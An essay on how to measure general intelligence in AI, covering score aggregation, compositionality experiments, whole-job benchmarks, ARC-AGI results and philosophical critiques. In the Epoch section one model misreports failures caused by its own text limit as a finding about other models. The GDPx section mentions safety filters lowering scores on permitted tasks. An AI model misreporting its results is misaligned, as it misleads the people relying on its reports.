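When a system gets full marks in everything, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the lowest score are all 100. A thought experiment suggests that the problem of combining scores remains even then.

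An engineer builds ten programs, each perfect at one of the ten abilities and useless at the rest. She adds a switch that sends each of the evaluator's questions to the right program. A request for an integral goes to the mathematics program, and a question about a story from two days ago goes to the memory program, so the system scores 100%.

A tenant then sends it a video of a damp wall, asking in the voiceover whether the damp has spread since the video she sent last week and what the repair might cost. The vision program can detect the stain, the hearing program can transcribe her words, the memory program has last week's video, and the mathematics program can multiply an area by a price. But the switch sends the question to only one of them, and none of them can answer it alone.

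The engineer could improve the switch so that it calls on several programs in turn. It would have to work out that "over there" in the tenant's speech refers to the left corner of the picture, that only last week's video matters, and that someone has to measure the stain before anyone can price the repair. The improved switch would do much of what we normally call thinking. The same difficulty arises for Fodor's dispatcher, the part that would have to decide where each piece of information goes. But the evaluator has tested only the ten programs, not the switch, so both versions of the system score 100%.

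Building AI one function at a time has the same weakness. Suppose one team builds a memory that stores sentences, and another builds a vision program that produces lists of objects. Each does well on its own tests. When somebody connects them, the memory can't store where the objects were or what they looked like, because it was designed for sentences. The teams may have to rebuild both programs, and they couldn't have predicted this from the separate scores.

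Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, because many of their tests, such as the questions about films, draw on several abilities at once. Ten programs that passed the real tests would each have to be fairly general already, so a system made of them would be much harder to dismiss.

The answer is weaker for Burnell and colleagues, who want some tasks to isolate a single ability so that evaluators can diagnose weaknesses precisely. The more a task isolates one ability, the less it reveals about whether the abilities work together. A small set of tests also cannot cover every combination, because ten abilities form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

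Separate scores may still help predict how a system will do on mixed tasks. If the parts are nearly separate, as in Simon's building, their scores may predict short tasks well. The thought experiment shows only that high scores on the parts don't guarantee success at combining them. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems often have this problem.

### Experiments on combining skills

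In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested language models on questions such as "What is the telephone code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born?" To answer, a model has to know that she was born in Mexico and that Mexico's code is 52, and combine the two facts. Among cases where a model answered both simple questions correctly, they measured how often it still got the combined question wrong, and called this share the compositionality gap. It was about 40% for the GPT-3 models of the time and didn't shrink in larger models, although these knew more facts.

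This is a clear example of parts that work separately but fail in combination. The gap narrowed, however, when the models wrote out the intermediate question and answer before giving the final answer. Much of the difficulty therefore came from combining the facts in a single step.

Skill-Mix, a test from 2023, used more varied combinations. It randomly chose several language skills, such as metaphor or a particular kind of argument, and asked a model to use them all in a few sentences on a random topic. There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills from a list of a hundred, so a model can't have seen examples of most of them. GPT-4 could often combine five skills, while most other models of the time struggled with more than two or three. This suggests that models can learn a general ability to combine skills, at least in short texts.

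In the experiments on Claude's shared workspace described earlier, suppressing the workspace damaged two-step reasoning but left some simpler tasks almost intact. This makes it more likely that the ability to combine skills is separate from the skills themselves. If so, a test of individual facts or skills could miss damage to the mechanism that combines them.

All of these tasks are small, and the examiner usually specifies which skills to combine. In ordinary work, people have to work out for themselves what a task requires and may need to combine dozens of skills over several days. Researchers have recently started to test AI on such work directly.

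### Tests of whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects from many fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) presents it as a way to find out whether progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning leads to automation of real work. It has 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

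The best system automated 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Each system could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs, while a second copy checked the work and sent it back for revision. The highest rate has risen sixfold in less than a year, partly because of better software around the models.

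In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the three-dimensional model the picture was supposed to be based on was misshapen and had no surface textures. The picture might have scored well on a test of image generation alone, but the client needed a picture and a model that matched.

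Failures like this have led people to connect the low automation rates with jagged profiles. A commenter on an article by Epoch AI contrasts GPT-5's 57% on the ten abilities with its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, and concludes that a model's readiness for work depends on its weakest abilities. The comparison leaves out how people would do on the same projects. Most well-educated adults would also fail many of them, because they can't make an animated advertisement or design a ring on a computer. A low automation rate may therefore reflect missing professional skill rather than an inability to combine skills. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

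Another finding suggests that difficulty combining abilities doesn't explain every failure. If models failed mainly because small errors and forgotten decisions pile up, they should do worse on projects that take people longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Models still could not do some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, yet they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A missing ability explains the music failure better than poor coordination does, and it could have been predicted from a list of abilities that includes hearing.

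AI compares much more favourably with people on OpenAI's test GDPval. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, which come with the files a worker would need. Experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that, in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching people in nearly all sectors. OpenAI now uses an internal successor with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this newer test, but the article doesn't give either model's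 score.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test different kinds of work at different levels of difficulty, so the gap between their results could have several causes. Transformer identified one that bears on combining abilities. Models did well when given all the necessary information, but less well in occupations that require people to build up connections over time or work out what a client really wants. Such work requires deciding what is relevant, which Fodor considered the hardest part of thinking to isolate.

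GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, leaves more of that work to the AI. In its finance tasks, the system has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first in November with only 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in fields such as biology, so the ranking doesn't reflect ability alone.

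Even GDPx consists of tasks that somebody wrote down and separated from the rest of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) make this criticism of the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

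Epoch AI tried to get closer to real jobs by testing AI on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

The difference between 65% and failure is the difference between two ways of combining scores. The average allows a good analysis to make up for an unreadable chart, but a manager wants both. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each with an independent chance of 65%, it would meet all ten only

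$$0.65^{10} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the time. To get half of its work accepted, it would have to meet each requirement about 93% of the time. In reality, the requirements aren't independent and a manager may overlook a small fault, but the example shows how a model can improve steadily on the parts for years before it completes many whole tasks.

In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. It could run the experiment and write up the results, but it didn't connect the missing answers to the text limit it had set.

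The overall result is the same for more recent models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees. But the standard is for one research organisation's staff, and many intelligent people wouldn't meet it either. Hong and colleagues also had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

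Some people judge the same models much more favourably. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He asked the model to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for at most 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. This required many abilities at once, although a promising plan may not produce the income he asked for. His definition also contains a rule for combining results, since a system can fail a sizeable minority of tasks and still be good at "most" of them. Under the lowest-score rule, a single bad ability would disqualify it.

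### What happens when evaluators add tests of the whole

Burnell and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They added the two composites, problem solving and social cognition, because their eight basic faculties interact and build on one another. One of the eight, executive functions, covers part of what the switch does in the thought experiment, since it includes setting goals, resolving conflicts between them and changing from one task to another. Burnell and colleagues also say that faculty tests can't replace tests of the complete work a system will do. In their view, the work tests help people decide whether to use a system, and the faculty tests help explain why it fails.

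This is a sensible way to evaluate AI, but how well it defends the method depends on what the method was meant to do. If an evaluator needs more tests to find out whether the abilities work together, the separate results weren't enough to judge the system as a whole, and the third premise is false. A defender can reply that combining abilities is itself an ability, which the original list left out. This reply is reasonable for general skills such as planning, which a system may use in almost any task. It is less convincing if each new combination of abilities needs its own test, because then the list has no end and the evaluator is back to testing tasks one by one.

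Researchers could find out which of these is closer to the truth by giving many AI systems separate tests of abilities, together with tasks that combine those abilities. They could use half of the systems to work out how the separate scores relate to success on the combined tasks, then try to predict how the other half will do. If the predictions are accurate, the separate scores contain most of what matters and premise three is nearly right. If two systems with the same profile often differ greatly on the combined tasks, the profile is missing something important. The same experiment would help researchers choose an average, since they could pick the formula that predicts best for each kind of task.

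Some evidence suggests that such predictions can work. Zhou and colleagues' ratings predicted fairly well which questions a model would answer correctly, and many of those questions made several demands at once. But the questions were short texts with checkable answers, unlike most practical work.

Adding the new tests to the total would also be a mistake. A system that gets full marks on eight basic faculties and zero on both composites would average 80% with equal weights, even though it can't solve a practical problem or take part in a conversation. A test of whether the parts work together is useful only if failing it can overturn a high average. Burnell and colleagues partly avoid the problem by not adding up the faculties and by treating a serious weakness in any of them as a failure to match human generality. Their final verdict therefore relies on something close to the lowest-score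 rule, with an exception for missing senses so that people like Keller don't fail it.

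## General intelligence as the capacity to learn new abilities

A system could pass every test on a list, combine its abilities well, and still be unable to learn anything the list leaves out. One objection to ability-by-ability assessment is that such a system would lack the very thing that makes people generally intelligent. The argument has four steps:

1. People acquire abilities that no list foresaw.
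2. The capacity to acquire them is what makes people generally intelligent.
3. A list records only abilities that a system has already acquired.
4. A system could therefore get full marks on the list without being generally intelligent.

The first step is easy to support. Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, so a psychologist who listed human abilities 10,000 years ago would have left out reading and writing, which now make up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total. The people of her time would have done well on her list, and they could also have learned to read if someone had taught them. A machine built to match her list might have earned the same marks without being able to learn to read. The second and third steps are more controversial.

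### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* supports the second step by defining a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests Chollet designed, bases its definition of AGI on this one.

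Chollet doesn't measure skill directly because developers can buy it. With enough training data, or enough rules that programmers write by hand, a system can become good at almost any fixed task without being able to learn the next one. If we leave out the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly

$$I = \text{average over tasks } T \text{ of } \frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T}$$

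Here $P_T$ is what the system knew about the task before it started, and $E_T$ is the experience it got from practice. $G_T$, the generalization difficulty, is how much the situations it has to handle differ from those it practised on.

Suppose two programs learn a card game, and each then wins 60% of its games under slightly changed rules. Program A practised on 100 games and program B on 100,000. Let the built-in knowledge of each be worth another 100 games, and let the generalization difficulty be 0.5 for both. Then

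$$I_A = \frac{0.5}{100 + 100} = 0.0025, \qquad I_B = \frac{0.5}{100 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.000005$$

Program A is about 500 times as intelligent as B by this measure, though nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play. A third program that never practised, but whose developer wrote 100,000 games' worth of strategy into it, would score about the same as B. If B had also practised under the changed rules, its generalization difficulty would be close to zero and its score would fall further.

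Counting games is a simplification. Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. He counts only experience that is relevant to the task and new to the system. Program B's later games would mostly repeat what it had learned from earlier ones, so the real gap could be much smaller than 500.

The definition is hard to apply to people, because nobody knows how to measure what an adult already knows about card games from evolution and thirty years of life. Chollet addresses this by using tasks that require only core knowledge, such as counting and the idea that objects still exist when out of sight. Nearly everyone has this knowledge from early childhood, so no examinee gains much from extra schooling.

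It is also debatable whether efficient learning is all there is to intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that learning efficiently is one way of showing intelligence. This seems right, since an old carpenter may pick up new techniques more slowly than his apprentice and still solve far more of the unexpected problems on a building site. If general intelligence is the capacity to cope with a wide range of problems, both the carpenter's accumulated skill and the apprentice's quickness are part of it.

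### A measure that uses no abilities

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence without mentioning any particular ability. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they describe it informally as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They set out the mathematics at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

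An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed and the player keeps them if she correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are weighted towards heads, an intelligent player will notice after a while and switch to guessing two.

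The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which for this purpose is just a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
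- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the total, which halves with every extra bit.

The sum favors agents that do well in many different environments. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. An agent like Deep Blue collects reward in a tiny part of $E$ and almost none elsewhere.

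There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count more toward its score.

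The weights fall steeply as environments become more complex, so one environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts as much as 1,024 that take 20 bits each. Running a shop or teaching a class would take an enormous program to simulate, so an agent could fail at both with almost no effect on its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. Legg and Hutter don't have to list abilities, but they still have to decide how much each success is worth, as does anyone who adds up ten scores.

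Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build.

Legg and Hutter also disagree with Chollet about prior knowledge. An agent that already has the right strategy for many environments collects reward from its first move, and their formula doesn't lower its score for having that knowledge built in. The card-playing program with 100,000 games' worth of built-in strategy would score at least as well as one that learned the game quickly.

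### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn of the dangers of advanced AI, defend the second step with an argument from evolution. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare humans with the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they designed. Our ancestors rarely had to build anything more complicated than a spear, so natural selection can't have favoured a talent for building aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it favoured skill at solving problems in general.

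They add that generality depends on how a person learns. When Alice and Beth move to a new town, Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been, and what she has learned would even help her plan the streets of another town.

This is a good argument against a mind with a separate inborn device for each task, but hardly anyone believes in such a mind. A defender of specialised parts can reply that a carpenter builds a wardrobe with a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, each of which does a small part of many jobs, and needs no special tool for wardrobes. People might be general because they have enough such mental tools, with no single capacity behind them. New abilities would then be new combinations of old parts, and a list of the parts could cover abilities that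 nobody has thought of yet.

If people learn new abilities by combining more basic ones, it matters which kind an evaluator lists. Mathematics and reading, which Hendrycks and colleagues list, are cultural inventions and seem more like learned abilities. The attention, memory and reasoning on Burnell and colleagues' list are better candidates for basic ones. This account of learning also has to explain what chooses and combines the basic abilities, and how practice seems to create new ones. For example, an adult who has read for years recognises a word at a glance, while a beginner works through the letters.

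Neither side has a precise theory. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define generality formally, and say only that it comes in degrees. One of their examples is AlphaGo, which is usually considered narrow. The trained program couldn't play chess, but a later variant of its learning algorithm broke chess records and also learned Atari video games. Whether AlphaGo was narrow therefore depends on whether one means the trained program or the method that trained it.

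### Tests of learning

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test alongside his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the examinee must apply the same rule to a new grid. Since the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, memorising old solutions should help very little.

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems scored below 20% on this test until 2024. ARC Prize then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best models scored about 3% in May 2025. By that December, ARC Prize had measured 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that used Gemini 3 Pro to revise its answers repeatedly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. Small teams whose programs have to run offline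 have reached a similar score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that their best result in ARC Prize's annual contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

Some of these gains may come from preparing for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third version, warns that even a carefully designed set of puzzles becomes vulnerable when developers produce training data aimed at it. The new version therefore replaced the puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

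Animal psychologists face a similar situation. They can't tell a rat what its goal is, so they have to guide it with food. Legg and Hutter note that this makes results harder to interpret, because the test then measures both working out what the task is and solving it. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately tests both together, on the view that people often have to set their own goals in unfamiliar situations.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with $L$ levels of which the player completes the first $k$:

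$$\text{score} = \frac{\min\big(1 + 2 + \dots + k,\ \ e_1 + 2e_2 + \dots + k\,e_k\big)}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}, \qquad e_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $e_l$ is the player's efficiency on level $l$, $h_l$ is the number of actions in the human baseline for that level, and $a_l$ is the number the player took. In a game with three levels, weighted 1, 2 and 3, a program might match the human baseline on level 1, take twice as many actions on level 2, and never complete level 3. It would score 1 point for the first level and $2 \times (1/2)^2 = 0.5$ for the second, out of a possible 6, which is 25%. Because the ratio is squared, a program that needs ten times as many actions as people gets only 1% of the points for a level, so trying everything at random scores poorly.

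The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize was describing it as the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to beat.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it announced that humans score 100%. People did solve every game, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

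### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch, no leading model scored even 1%. Nine months later, one had a perfect score, though only under favourable conditions:

| Results published | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
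| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories to fit the model's input.

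OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game again each time, using only a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

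The effect on GPT-6 Astra was even larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness, its best score across six levels of reasoning effort was 62.7%, at maximum effort. How well Astra learned a game thus depended more on what it could remember of its earlier attempts than on how long it thought before each move.

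It is unclear which score is fairer. The standard harness treats all models alike, but it discards their reasoning after every move, which would make a person play badly too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's rule, which allows general settings available to every customer but not software designed for the benchmark. The rule makes sense because the people who write a custom harness can do the learning for the model. This happened when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a handmade harness for one game, and it scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so its 99.9% is much better evidence that the model itself can learn them.

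### Why a perfect score is not AGI

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Before the launch, it tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, AI now learns unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people.

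ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games are a small sample of such skills. Unlike most situations in real life, they have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had earlier argued that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

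ARC Prize designs its tests to find things that people learn easily and AI doesn't. A low score reveals such a gap. Because other gaps may remain even after AI gets a perfect score, ARC Prize then moves on to a new test. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require examinees to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

The score also differs from Chollet's definition because it counts the actions a model takes in a game but not what the model learned beforehand. Chollet's formula would also divide by that prior learning, but nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games their models trained on. Anthropic, for instance, developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the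 hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning. The two explanations are compatible. Neither the Witness results nor Ning's explanation is about Astra. But if a model has practised on thousands of similar games, the small number of actions it takes in a new one partly reflects that practice, as with the card-playing program that had played 100,000 games.

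Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. Astra's best run cost $18,817. The semi-private set that ARC Prize uses for such tests has 55 games, so this is about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses, mostly for their time. The electricity needed to power a brain for the length of a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Finally, ARC-AGI-3 only requires a player to remember a game until it ends. It doesn't test whether a model could still play the same game a week later. A model could get a perfect score on it and still get zero for long-term memory storage, which is the score GPT-5 got for that ability on the list of ten.

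### Learning as an item on the list

Defenders of ability-by-ability assessment can reject the third step of the argument because learning is itself an ability, so evaluators can put it on the list. Burnell and colleagues include it as a faculty, and Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a model can still use a new method a week after learning it. A system that got full marks on either list would have shown that it can learn.

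This is a good reply if the tests are demanding enough, but tidying a table using last week's method is much less demanding than learning to read. A fixed test of learning also becomes less informative as developers prepare for it, so evaluators have to keep inventing new tasks to find out whether a system can acquire unforeseen abilities.

No single weight for learning can reflect both what a system can do now and what it could become. Suppose one system has full marks in nine abilities and zero in learning, while another has full marks in learning and zero in the other nine. With equal weights, they score 90 and 10 out of 100. After some years of teaching, the second might reach 100, while the first would still be at 90. But today the second, like a newborn baby, can't plan a journey. An evaluator interested in current ability should therefore prefer the first, and one interested in potential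 should prefer the second.

Chollet's definition suggests that learning produces the other nine abilities and so shouldn't be treated as their equal. This is partly true of people, since nobody is born able to read or do algebra. But learning also depends on the other abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol learned the games badly until it could remember its own reasoning, and a child who can't follow speech will learn little from a lesson. This fits a model in which abilities help one another grow, as van der Maas and colleagues propose, better than one in which they all come from a single capacity.

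Language models learn in two different ways, whereas a person uses much the same capacity to learn to read at six and to learn a new job at forty. A model learns mathematics during training, when its developer adjusts its internal connections using vast amounts of text. Once the model is in use, those connections usually stay fixed, and it learns only from its input. The ARC tests measure this second kind of learning, which didn't produce the other abilities on the list. An evaluator who adds an item for learning has to decide which kind to test. For example, a company that wants a model to handle next year's tax rules needs to know whether the model can learn them from its input or whether its developer will have to train it again.

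## The view that there is no single general intelligence to measure

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is a single capacity. Anyone who says that a list of abilities misses what makes people generally intelligent assumes that it is. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a list can't leave out such a capacity, but the scores on the list can't add up to a measure of it either.

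### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, the idea that someone could rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Many forecasts rely on this model. AI starts out narrow, rises to the human level and then becomes superintelligent, which means that it far exceeds people at almost everything. The argument against the model has four steps:

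1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody has a non-arbitrary way to sort them into types or to decide how much each type should count.
4. Any single score for general intelligence therefore depends on arbitrary choices, and other choices that are just as reasonable could give a very different score.

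The first step is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they weighted environments by simplicity, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every such weighting is arbitrary. Sorting tasks into types is also a problem, because driving counts twice if driving in Paris and driving in Mumbai are separate types. It is also unclear whether vision belongs with solving verbal puzzles, though picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing. Leaving vision out ignores a large part of human thought, but an evaluator who includes it has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the puzzles.

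On this view, human strengths are one pattern among many. People's plans fail almost at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and people can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Apes presumably have some general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that blaming a self-driving car for losing at chess would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for being bad at what dolphins do. But they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

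The weights given to different abilities would hardly matter if all abilities rose and fell together, and test scores do correlate, both among people and among AI models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner's theory of separate intelligences against this. That is weak support, because the evidence counts against the independence he claimed. Their better answer is that correlations among people only show which abilities go together in one species.

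### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do and inwardly familiar if it works by the same mechanisms. Turing's imitation game tests only outward familiarity, through typed conversation. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is stranger than either because it didn't evolve and doesn't need food or a mate.

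They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that AI needn't match people before it surpasses them. A language model that already beats people at some tasks would have to get worse at them to have a human pattern of abilities. Anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a warning that more powerful systems are coming might therefore wait too long.

Strange intelligence should make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives it a completely wrong label. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although some critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool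 nearly everyone without casting doubt on human intelligence. They conclude that an odd failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. An above-average IQ score, which language models can achieve, doesn't show that a system has general intelligence either.

This is convincing for isolated errors, but some failures matter much more than others. A program can occasionally mistake a strawberry for a poodle and still achieve most of its goals, but one that forgets everything overnight will struggle with almost any goal that takes longer than a day, such as nursing a patient or running a shop. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, that is a large loss of generality, even if nobody can say exactly how large. An evaluator can still argue from a failure, but has to show that it blocks many goals, not just that no person would have failed in the same way.

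Their argument favours profiles over totals, because adding up the scores requires arbitrary weights. But it also counts against the lists of abilities used to build the profiles. Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities because they regard humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. A list of human abilities omits strengths that people lack, and it makes any other mind look uneven. If an evaluator scores systems by the percentage of people they outperform, the median person gets about 50 on every ability by definition. If the list were instead based on dolphin abilities and scored against dolphins, people would have the uneven profile.

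### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, goes further and denies that even people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast, as he was leaving Meta, that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

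Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he means that, in theory, a system could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and AI models approximate Turing machines, which are theoretical computers that can carry out any computation given unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that people invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

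Hassabis's distinction answers the point about chess, because a slow learner with limited memory can still learn many things. But his standard is too low to pick out general intelligence, because a home computer from the 1980s could run any learning program that exists today if it had enough extra memory and time. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes the related point in a comment at Daily Nous that a universal machine can imitate any other machine but usually runs much more slowly, which could make it much less intelligent.

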